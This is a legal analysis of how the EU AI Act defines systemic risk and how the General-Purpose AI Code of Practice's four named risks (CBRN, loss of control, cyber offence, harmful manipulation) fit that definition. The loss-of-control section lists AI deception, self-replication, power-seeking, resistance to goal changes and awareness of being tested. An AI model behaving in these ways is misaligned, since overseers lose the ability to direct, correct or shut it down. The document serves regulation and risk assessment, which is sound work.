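# The EU Code of Practice's four named risks and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk

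## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models and the Code that accompanies them

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, the finished products and services that people use. It sorts these into four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring down to uses with little or no risk. Chapter V separately covers the models that many of those products run on. The chapter's strictest rules apply to a small group of models with what the Act calls systemic risk, which is roughly large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

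Chapter V gives little detail about what a company must do in practice. To fill in the detail, the Commission, the EU's executive body, published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign and follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security Chapter lists four risks that every signatory of the chapter must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of human control over a model, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

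### How a model comes to count as having systemic risk

A model is the trained core of an AI product. One model can run a chatbot, a coding assistant and another company's customer-service tool at the same time. The Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The definition applies however the model is released, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The *provider* is the company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, even if it charges nothing.

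That definition contains no number. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts the working boundary at 10^23 floating-point operations of training compute. A floating-point operation is a single calculation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals, and training compute is the total number of these calculations used to make the model. All providers of general-purpose models must meet the basic duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

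The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, sets out two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk. The model may have *high-impact capabilities*, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Or the Commission may decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises on the Act.

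High-impact capabilities are hard to measure directly, so the AI Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the threshold CSET gives for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a provider may contest this presumption by demonstrating from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). The Commission can also classify a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk.

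The models in the class may change over time because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers that predates the Code, explains that this may happen as the state of the art advances and as society adapts to more capable models. The compute threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it, which Article 51 empowers it to do.

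The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Safety and Security Chapter were worried about this gap between a moving definition and a fixed number. In their statement at the head of the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to comply. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add other criteria or make the presumption easier to contest. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

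The Code's chairs wanted the Commission to state clearly that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. Even a serious harm may therefore fall outside the Act's definition of systemic risk if older, weaker models can cause it just as well.

### The duties that Article 55 adds

A provider of a model with systemic risk keeps its basic duties and takes on four more. The list below follows the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision:

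- (a) evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
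- (d) protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Article 3 of the Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

Point (b) matters most in any argument about scope. It covers "possible" systemic risks, so a provider cannot wait for harm to occur, and it applies from the development stage, before anyone outside the company has used the model. Point (b) names no specific risks, so to find out what they have to assess, providers must turn to the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which describes only broad areas of harm, such as public health and fundamental rights. The same uncertainty affects point (a), because a provider cannot test for systemic risks without some idea of which risks to test for. It affects the incident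 and cybersecurity duties less, because the Act defines a serious incident separately and a provider can secure its model against theft without first settling what counts as systemic.

According to CSET, providers needed a Code because the Act requires them to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" without making clear what that means in practice.

### What the Code is and who wrote it

A code of practice under Article 56 of the Act sets out how providers can meet their duties in Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office's task is to "encourage and facilitate" the drafting (Article 56, ai-act-law.eu), and it does not have to write the code itself. It may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society groups, academics and independent experts may support the work. Providers can use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a formal European technical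 standard) replaces it.

Article 56 also requires the AI Office to aim to ensure that a code covers, among other things, the identification of the "type and nature" of systemic risks at Union level, including their sources where appropriate. This bears directly on the four named risks, because it means lawmakers expected the drafters of a code to say something about which risks count, even though Article 55 does not list them.

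Thirteen independent experts developed the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, smaller companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a repost of the Commission's announcement. The Commission appointed the chairs and vice-chairs, who led the drafting of the safety chapter over nine months and several rounds of comments. They wrote that the task had required "difficult trade-offs" under challenging legal constraints. The final version came out about ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May 2025. If there had been no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have set common rules through an implementing act, a form of binding EU decision.

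The Code has three chapters, described on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Transparency chapter gives providers a standard form for documenting their models, and the Copyright chapter offers practical ways to meet the Act's requirement for a copyright policy. Both correspond to Article 53 and are open to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the small number of providers whose models have systemic risk.

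The documentation form and the copyright policy don't involve a search for large-scale harms, so only the Safety and Security Chapter is relevant to the comparison with the Act's definition. Under that chapter, a signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and limits systemic risk across its models. Before putting a model on the market, it carries out a full four-step assessment. It identifies the systemic risks that may stem from the model, analyses each of them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safety or security measures and starts again from the first step. It then reports the result for that model to the AI Office in a Model Report.

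The four named risks come in at the identification step. Any risk a signatory leaves out at that step is not analyzed in the later steps, and nobody has to decide whether it is acceptable.

### Who has signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. In September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, though the Commission cautions that some signatures may take time to appear. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has signed only the Safety and Security Chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta has not signed any chapter. It announced its refusal in July 2025, and Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*,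 still counted it among the non-signatories a year later.

A company can sign the Code without having a model with systemic risk. Article 56 lets providers of other general-purpose models limit their commitment to the Article 53 duties, and several of the smaller European signatories probably have no model near the threshold. In 2026, the European Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it.

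Article 55 still applies to Meta if it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market. Providers that have not signed the Code must show the Commission that they have adequate alternative means of compliance, and the Commission asks them to report how they intend to comply. The Act's definition of systemic risk binds all providers, including those that have not committed to the Code's minimum of four risks.

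### When the rules apply

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The article on fines did not take effect on that date, as the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows, so for the first year providers had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them.

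The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now request information and access to a model for its own evaluations, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The Commission describes the dialogues as its first choice and the formal powers as a fallback, but the AI Office issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some of them concerned model safety, security and independent evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

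Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models already on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The amendments of July 2026, which the EU calls the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the start date of the rules for general-purpose models, although the main duties for high-risk AI systems now begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

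Since August 2026, a provider that neglects a systemic risk can face a fine, so it has a practical interest in knowing which harms the term covers. The Act's definition is open-ended, while the Code lists four risks that signatories must always assess. This raises the question of how systemic risks outside that list are handled.

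## What the Act counts as a systemic risk

The Act's definition of systemic risk stands in Article 3(65), on the page where the European Commission publishes Article 3. A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models";
- it has "a significant impact on the Union market", either through the models' reach or through negative effects, present or reasonably foreseeable, on one of five interests: fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety and society as a whole;
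- it "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a remote chance of mass deaths can be as great a risk as a near-certain harm of moderate size. Article 3 does not define "significant", "reach", "at scale" or "value chain", and Article 3(65) sets no numerical threshold, so two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it poses a particular systemic risk.

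Lawmakers took the term from banking. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace it from the bank failures of the 1930s to the crisis of 2008, after which EU law defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. Banks are connected, so the failure of one can bring down others. Article 3(65) still covers effects on the market and harm that spreads, but a risk can qualify without any system breaking down. It also requires a link to the capabilities of the most advanced models, a condition with no counterpart in banking law. Hacker and colleagues consider that link a mistake. Research on finance has for decades looked for systemic risk in the interaction between institutions, while Article 3(65) ties it to what individual models can do.

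### The conditions that most large-scale harms can meet

The five protected interests are broad. Fundamental rights alone include privacy, free expression and protection from discrimination, and "society as a whole" has almost no limits. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, the Commission's guidance includes risks to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that providers must assess, alongside safety and loss of control. The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) covers serious harm to property or the environment. Article 3(65) mentions neither, so anyone who wants to bring environmental damage under the definition of systemic risk has to argue that it affects health, rights or society.

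The harm can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a provider has to consider damage that has not happened yet, but only if it could reasonably be expected.

A risk can meet the market condition through reach or through negative effects. The plural in "their reach" suggests that the definition means the reach of the models, not of the risk. On a literal reading, a risk could meet the condition because a huge number of people and companies use the models, without separate proof of an effect on any of the five interests. Some harm is still necessary, since Article 3(2) defines risk by harm. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria the Commission uses to decide whether a model has systemic risk, comes closest to measuring reach. It presumes a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, but Article 3(65) does not adopt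 that number.

The Act's requirement of an impact on the market can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the impact must be economic. The Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, supports this reading because it gives the EU power to harmonise rules for the internal market. Hacker and colleagues prefer the broad reading. They argue that the Union market is created by law and founded partly on fundamental rights, so serious damage to those rights is itself damage to the market. They point out that the definition derives the market impact from, among other things, negative effects on fundamental rights. They concede that this wording does not settle the matter, because a market impact must still be shown separately, and they would like lawmakers to delete the market impact condition.

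In practice, the narrow reading would still cover a large epidemic or an attack on a power grid, because either would cause great economic losses. The choice between the readings matters for harms to dignity, reputation or public debate, where the economic effect can be indirect and hard to measure.

The value chain condition is the easiest to meet. The value chain runs from the provider, through the companies that build products on the model (which Article 3(68) calls downstream providers), to the people who use those products. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model partly by its capacity to be built into many downstream systems, so almost any serious fault in such a model can reappear in each product built on it.

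### Three readings of "specific to"

Most of the filtering happens in the words "specific to". Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read them.

Under what can be called the category reading, a type of harm is systemic only if it occurs with the most advanced models and no others. People can already use older models to help with cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination campaigns, and to some extent with bioterrorism, so a rule written for large-scale risk would cover almost none of the harms usually discussed as systemic risks.

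Under the level reading, a type of harm that also exists with weaker models still counts as a systemic risk if the combination of its probability and severity is significantly higher with the most advanced models. This fits the definition of risk in Article 3(2), which treats risk as a matter of degree, and the statement in the Act's preamble that systemic risks increase with model capabilities. An awkward consequence, which Hacker and colleagues acknowledge, is that a harm about equally likely and equally severe with weak and strong models is not systemic, however bad it is.

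The presence reading is the broadest. It requires only that the most advanced models have the capability behind the harm, even if many other models have it too. Writing fluent text and producing images would both count, so false statements and biased output could qualify as systemic risks without any comparison between models.

Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be this open, but they conclude that the level reading prevails. One reason is that Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. Another is that the Code's list of dangerous capabilities is much more specific than "can write text". In the September 2025 draft of the same paper, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) add that the term "high-impact" ought to mean something more than the general impact of generating text. They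 also warn that if harm to privacy or reputation were enough to put a model in the class, nearly every general-purpose model would belong there.

The European Commission has taken a similar view. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code, describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Article 3(65) itself refers to high-impact capabilities. The Commission's wording is only slightly different, but it favours a comparison between models.

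The case for the level reading is fairly strong, partly because it comes from scholars who would have preferred the opposite result, but it is still an academic interpretation. It is also difficult to apply, because a provider has to compare its model with weaker ones, and neither Article 3 nor the paper specifies which weaker models to use or how large an increase is "significant". A company may find only a small increase over last year's best model, while the same harm may look new when compared with a small model from several years ago.

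Hacker and colleagues would solve the problem by amending the Act. In their view, lawmakers merged the question of what a systemic risk is with the question of which companies should carry the heaviest duties. There are good reasons to limit those duties to a few companies, such as sparing small firms and concentrating enforcement where the danger is greatest, but they don't imply that other models are harmless. As an example of serious harm from ordinary technology, Hacker and colleagues cite image models, well short of the frontier, that people use to make fake nude pictures of others.

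### Which models are the most advanced

The comparison also depends on Article 3(64), which defines high-impact capabilities by reference to "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The September 2025 draft gives two interpretations of that phrase.

Under the dynamic interpretation, the most advanced models are those currently in the lead, such as the top five in a public ranking, so the group changes with each major release. Hacker and colleagues note that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could lose this status within months because competitors had released better models, even though its users, its place in other companies' products and its capacity for harm stayed the same. They add that companies tend to move their safety staff to newer models, so an old model might leave the strict regime just as its maintenance declines. Providers also could not plan for duties that depended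 on when their competitors released models.

On the static interpretation, the phrase could refer to the best models of August 2024, when the Act entered into force, or to a level of capability that changes only slightly over time. Once a model qualified, it would continue to qualify. Hacker and colleagues prefer this interpretation. They argue that the dynamic one would undermine the compute threshold, because a model could pass 10^25 operations and trigger the presumption of high-impact capabilities, yet immediately avoid classification if it was not among the most advanced models at the time.

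This last argument is weaker than the others. The Act lets providers contest the presumption and lets the Commission update the threshold, so lawmakers seem to have expected that the threshold would not always match a model's capabilities. The Commission has also rejected the static interpretation. According to the draft, paragraph 38 of the Commission's guidelines provides that there is no fixed level of high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues no longer argue for the static interpretation in the main text of the version they published at a conference in June 2026, but they still complain about a moving target.

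The choice affects the scope of the definition as well as the list of covered models. Suppose the best models of one year make a certain kind of fraud much easier, and two years later cheap models do so equally well, making the fraud more common and harder to stop. On the dynamic interpretation, combined with the level reading, the risk may no longer be specific to the most advanced models, so it may not count as systemic. On the static interpretation it would still count, because the comparison would still be with models below the original level.

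### Help with a biological weapon, clause by clause

A user with some laboratory training might ask a model for help making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. Under Article 3(2), the provider has to consider how likely such an attack is and how many people it could hurt. The probability may be very low, but the severity is extreme, so the risk can still be large. The model mostly affects the probability, since it may allow people to succeed who would otherwise have failed.

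The next condition is that the risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Weaker models can give some help with the same project, and on the category reading this would exclude the risk. That is a good reason to reject the category reading, because the Act's preamble mentions biological weapons as a risk of these models. On the level reading, the risk counts if there is evidence that the most advanced models give an attacker significantly more help than weaker ones do. Hacker and colleagues think they typically do. In the draft they infer from the Code's automatic inclusion of CBRN risks that a difference of degree is enough. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the Code is a voluntary document that interprets the Act. The presence reading would include the risk without evidence that advanced models help more.

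Safeguards complicate this step because most large providers train their models to refuse requests of this kind, and a model that always refused would give an attacker no help. In the draft, Hacker and colleagues argue that the assessment must disregard such safeguards because Article 55 obliges providers to adopt them. Otherwise a company could avoid the duty to protect against a risk by citing the safeguards it already has. The published version is in tension with this argument, as it mentions near-perfect guardrails as a reason why an advanced model might not pose systemic risk. The draft's position fits the Act better, since under the Act a provider first identifies a risk and then reduces it.

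An outbreak would easily meet the market condition. It would harm public health, safety and public security, and it would disrupt trade and travel, so it would qualify even on the narrow economic reading. The model would not need wide reach, since one user would be enough to cause the outbreak.

The value chain condition is about how the model's capability spreads between companies, rather than how a pathogen spreads between people. If thousands of companies build products on the model, a user might get the same help through any of them, unless somebody has blocked it.

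The risk therefore meets the definition today on any reading except the category one. It could stop doing so on the dynamic interpretation. If widely available models became as helpful to an attacker as the best ones, the danger would be greater, but a lawyer could argue that help with biological weapons was no longer specific to the most advanced models.

### Carey's argument that the Act makes uncertainty permanent

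Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, sees a deeper problem than unclear wording. In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), he argues that lawmakers used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their own uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do. He says they "institutionalised" that uncertainty, meaning it became a stable and normal part of the law.

Part of the uncertainty is scientific. A law based on risk needs experts to identify the risks, and research on the harms of general-purpose models is young. Carey compares this with EU rules on fishing nets. Regulators set the mesh size so that small fish could escape, on scientific advice that this would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned the practice, since removing the largest fish left genetically poorer fish to breed.

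Carey calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive because it compares a model's capabilities with those of other models. The compute threshold is also backward-looking, since it is based on the performance of existing models. Both the definition and the threshold can change, and neither identifies the harms the law is meant to prevent. He thinks this postpones the decision about which harms matter and leaves it to others, chiefly the companies that build the models and help write the Code. He expects them to favour risks that engineers can measure, at the expense of fundamental rights. His evidence for this is the third draft of the Code, which the final text has since replaced.

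Carey also objects to the distinction between models and systems. The strict duties fall on the provider of the model, but people come to harm through the products built on it. A product that carries a systemic risk may face only transparency duties if it falls outside the Act's high-risk categories.

Carey is right that nobody can derive a list of harms from Article 3(65) alone, and his point about delegation does not depend on any particular draft. His charge of recursion is somewhat overstated. Under Article 3(64), a model need only "match" the most advanced ones, and people can test today's leading models, so the standard has definite content at any given time, even though it changes. On the level reading, the definition also excludes harms that are equally serious with old and new models, which is a substantive limit, whether or not it is a wise one. Carey does not conclude that general-purpose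 models should go unregulated.

### The same term in the Digital Services Act

EU lawmakers had already used the term in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms. Unlike the AI Act, that law does not define systemic risk. Article 34 lists four kinds that the largest platforms and search engines must assess: the spread of illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights; negative effects on civic debate, elections and public security; and effects on gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

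| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers of models with high-impact capabilities | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population |
| How the law describes the risk | A definition with three conditions | A list of four kinds, without a definition |
| Must the risk be specific to the most advanced services? | Yes, to high-impact capabilities | No |
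| Must it affect the Union market? | Yes | No |
| How harm spreads | Down the value chain, from a model into products | Among the users of a platform |

The first row means that a large platform keeps its duties under the Digital Services Act for as long as it keeps its users, even if a rival launches something more sophisticated. The third row matters more for which risks are covered. The Digital Services Act refers expressly to the right to non-discrimination, and a platform has to assess large-scale discrimination whether or not smaller platforms have the same problem. Under the AI Act, a model provider can argue that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk because weaker models discriminate just as much.

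Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. But they cite earlier scholarship that criticises the Digital Services Act's open list, arguing that without a core definition, the meaning of the term is open to political pressure and to negotiation by the platforms. The AI Act has a definition but no list, and scholars have criticised both laws for leaving too much to the companies.

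The AI Act and the Digital Services Act can both apply to the same product, such as a search engine that uses a general-purpose model to summarise its results. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model built into one of the largest platforms is presumed to comply with the AI Act if the platform follows the Digital Services Act's risk rules, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this presumption only if companies assess the model and the platform together, because a platform's recommendation algorithm may spread a model's harmful output to millions of people. Their main example is the sexualised images of real people that Grok, xAI's model, produced in large numbers on X.

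### Recital 110 and its two lists

The AI Act lists example harms in its preamble. *Recital 110* begins with a general, non-exhaustive list that covers major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

According to the recital, such risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its lifecycle. Other factors include misuse, reliability, fairness, security, autonomy, access to tools, how the provider releases the model, and the possibility that someone removes its guardrails. Hacker and colleagues rely on the reference to capabilities to support the level reading. The reference to reach in the same sentence gives some support to a wider definition, because a model can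 have many users without being especially capable. According to the next paragraph of the preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but a model can also belong to the class because of its reach.

The last part of Recital 110 is a second and more detailed list, which lawmakers attributed to "international approaches" without naming any. It has eight entries:

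- deliberate misuse, and unintended problems of control when a model does not follow human intent;
- CBRN risks, including lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities;
- the effects of a model's interaction with tools, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
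- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination, with risks to individuals, communities or societies;
- disinformation and harm to privacy, with threats to democratic values and human rights;
- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to a whole city, field of activity or community.

Three of the Code's four named risks have a clear counterpart in the list, and the fourth, harmful manipulation, overlaps with the entry on disinformation. The list's other entries, such as bias and privacy, have no named risk in the Code. Lawmakers did not rank the eight entries or separate catastrophic harms from everyday ones. The words "so far" show that the list records what experts were worried about when the Act was written.

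A provider cannot breach Recital 110, because in an EU law the articles create the duties and the recitals give the reasons for them. Lawmakers adopt both together, so when the wording of an article is unclear, courts and regulators consult the recitals to work out its purpose. They cannot use a recital to add a duty that the articles do not contain or to set aside a condition that the articles impose. Consistent with this role, Recital 110 describes risks that models "could pose" and contains no instructions.

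To fine a company for ignoring self-replication, the Commission would have to rely on Article 55 and show that the risk met the definition in Article 3(65). It could use the recital to argue that lawmakers had this kind of harm in mind. It could do the same in a case about bias, but on the level reading it would still need evidence that the most advanced models make bias significantly worse.

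## What the four named risks cover and what they leave out

Recital 110 of the AI Act creates no obligations for providers, but signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commit to addressing four named risks. Appendix 1.4 of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter describes each risk in two or three sentences. A signatory must identify all four for every model the chapter covers, even if it doubts that they apply, and must set measurable risk tiers for each. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the four risks as a "mandatory floor" for all providers of models with systemic risk, which is slightly too broad because they bind only signatories.

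The opening sentence of each entry sets most of its limits. Three of the four entries continue with "This includes", and the chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum that can be added to. A signatory therefore has to consider "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", which the CBRN entry mentions, but cannot treat it as the whole of the risk.

The chapter also commits signatories to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith where it is unclear, in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. This can broaden an entry when the harm is very severe, but it can also narrow one because Article 3(65) covers only risks specific to the most advanced models.

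### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

This entry covers the risk that a model enables CBRN attacks or accidents, either by helping people who would otherwise have failed or by helping capable people cause more damage. It includes every stage from design and acquisition to release and use, and covers dangerous materials as well as finished weapons. The word "accidents" makes it wider than the matching example in Recital 110, which emphasises weapons. For example, the entry would cover harm caused by a student who followed a model's advice and released a pathogen by mistake.

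The Code does not define a "significant" lowering of barriers. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a project that grades models against the four risks and uses a test called SOSBench for this one. A model loses marks if its answer leaves the requester more capable than general knowledge would. This is a sensible measure of danger, but the level reading of the Act requires a comparison with weaker models. A model could fail the test badly while giving no more help than models released a year earlier.

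Providers must assess the named risks, but they do not all assess them in the same way. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, providers keep considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks and report them to the AI Office. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so the AI Office cannot easily compare results across companies. Most evaluations also focus on a model's ordinary public release and are less consistent in covering programmes that give selected users special access.

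The CBRN entry does not cover conventional weapons, so a model that made it much easier to build powerful conventional explosives would pose no CBRN risk. Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk, mentions CBRN capabilities together with "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities", so the drafters had considered other weapons.

### Loss of control

The loss of control entry covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The word "reliably" makes the entry fairly broad, because it includes cases where operators can stop a model only some of the time. The other three entries begin with the risk of "enabling" something, usually an act by a person. The loss of control entry requires no malicious user, and it sets no threshold for how much damage an uncontrolled model must do.

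The entry then lists eight things from which the risk "may emerge": misalignment with human intent or values, self-reasoning (a model's ability to reason about itself, including whether someone is testing it), self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in its goals, power-seeking, and autonomously creating or improving other AI.

*Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of how well existing benchmarks fit the Code, says that the Code does not explicitly map the four risks to particular model capabilities and tendencies. This is overstated for loss of control, since that entry provides most of such a mapping. It is more accurate for the CBRN entry, where the study had to supply its own. The study's mapping combines knowledge of the weapons with a tendency to use capabilities destructively and a disregard for the law. However, the Code's wording requires neither tendency, because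 a model that answers a terrorist's questions lowers the barriers even if it has no such tendencies itself.

The loss of control entry refers to "humans", not just the provider's staff. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can no longer change or switch off the copies, but the people running them can. Publication alone is therefore probably not a loss of control, and neither is theft if the thief can direct the stolen model. The Code deals with theft through its separate security measures.

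### Cyber offence

The cyber entry covers the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". As with CBRN, a model may lower the barriers for malicious actors or increase the damage they can do. The Code's examples are automated discovery of vulnerabilities, writing code that exploits them, use in live operations, and scaling up attacks.

Read strictly, the opening sentence requires an attack to be both large-scale and sophisticated. That would exclude a skilful break-in at one small company, as well as millions of crude fraudulent emails. The second exclusion matters more, because cheap automation of simple attacks could do great damage in total. A less strict reading has some support, since the entry also mentions the scaling of attacks and, under the good-faith rule, signatories should consider the probability and severity of harm. *An Open Pipeline*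 describes the risk more broadly, as attacks that were previously too sophisticated "or" too large to mount.

Tests do not necessarily follow either reading. CySecBench, a benchmark in the same project, rates a model's answers to requests for offensive cyber capability, from a flat refusal to a complete answer with working code. The rating measures how willingly and fully a model helps, but not whether the resulting attack would be large or sophisticated.

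A model might also attack a computer network on its own initiative. The cyber entry fits this case awkwardly because it concerns "enabling" attacks and refers to malicious actors. But the case would fall under loss of control if the operators could not reliably direct the model, so the word "enabling" probably leaves no large gap in coverage.

### Harmful manipulation

The entry on harmful manipulation has the most conditions. It covers the risk that a model enables the "strategic distortion" of people's behaviour or beliefs. The distortion must target "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" and work through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Code does not define "strategic", but the word suggests a plan to change what people think or do. It does not define "high-stakes decision-makers" either. The term presumably covers people such as ministers, judges and military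 commanders, because manipulating even a few of them could have serious consequences.

The audience condition excludes the manipulation of a single ordinary person but does not clearly exclude fraud, which Appendix 1.4 never mentions by name. Criminals who used a model to write individually tailored scams for millions of people would be distorting behaviour strategically, at scale, through deception. A company would have a hard time arguing that the entry didn't cover this.

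The Code's entry on manipulation emphasises conversations of several turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, but it requires neither, because it introduces both with "particularly". An openly partisan chatbot that persuaded millions of voters through deceptive arguments could still fall within the entry. *An Open Pipeline*, in its plain-language version, describes manipulation more narrowly, as changing people's behaviour or beliefs without their noticing.

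The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which records discussions at a conference on AI governance, groups large-scale manipulation with psychological exploitation and children's safety. The Code's entry on manipulation mentions neither children nor psychological harm. A chatbot that left a large population of lonely users emotionally dependent on it would come within the entry only if the dependence resulted from a strategy to distort their behaviour.

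### Recital 110's examples compared with the four risks

The table below compares every example in Recital 110, as it appears on the European Commission's page, with Appendix 1.4. "Inside" means one of the four entries names the example. "Partly inside" means an entry covers only some forms of the example or only one cause of it. "Outside" means no entry names it, even if one of the four risks could lead to it.

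| Example in Recital 110 | Position | Deciding words in Appendix 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Major accidents | Partly inside | CBRN "attacks or accidents" |
| Disruption of critical sectors | Partly inside | "cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" |
| Serious consequences for public health and safety | Partly inside | CBRN "attacks or accidents" |
| Harm to democratic processes | Partly inside | "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" |
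| Harm to public security | Partly inside | CBRN attacks and "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" |
| Harm to economic security | Outside | None |
| Illegal content | Outside | None |
| False content | Partly inside | "strategic distortion" |
| Discriminatory content | Partly inside | "exploitation based on protected characteristics" |
| Intentional misuse | Partly inside | Only for CBRN, cyber-attacks and manipulation |
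| Unintended problems of control | Inside | "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" |
| CBRN risks | Inside | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Inside | "vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use" |
| Control of physical systems | Outside | None |
| Interference with critical infrastructure | Partly inside | "cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" |
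| Self-replication | Partly inside | "may emerge from" |
| Training other models | Partly inside | "autonomously creating or improving AI models" |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | Partly inside | "exploitation based on protected characteristics" |
| Disinformation | Partly inside | "strategic distortion" by "targeting large populations" |
| Harm to privacy | Outside | None |
| Chain reactions | Outside | None |

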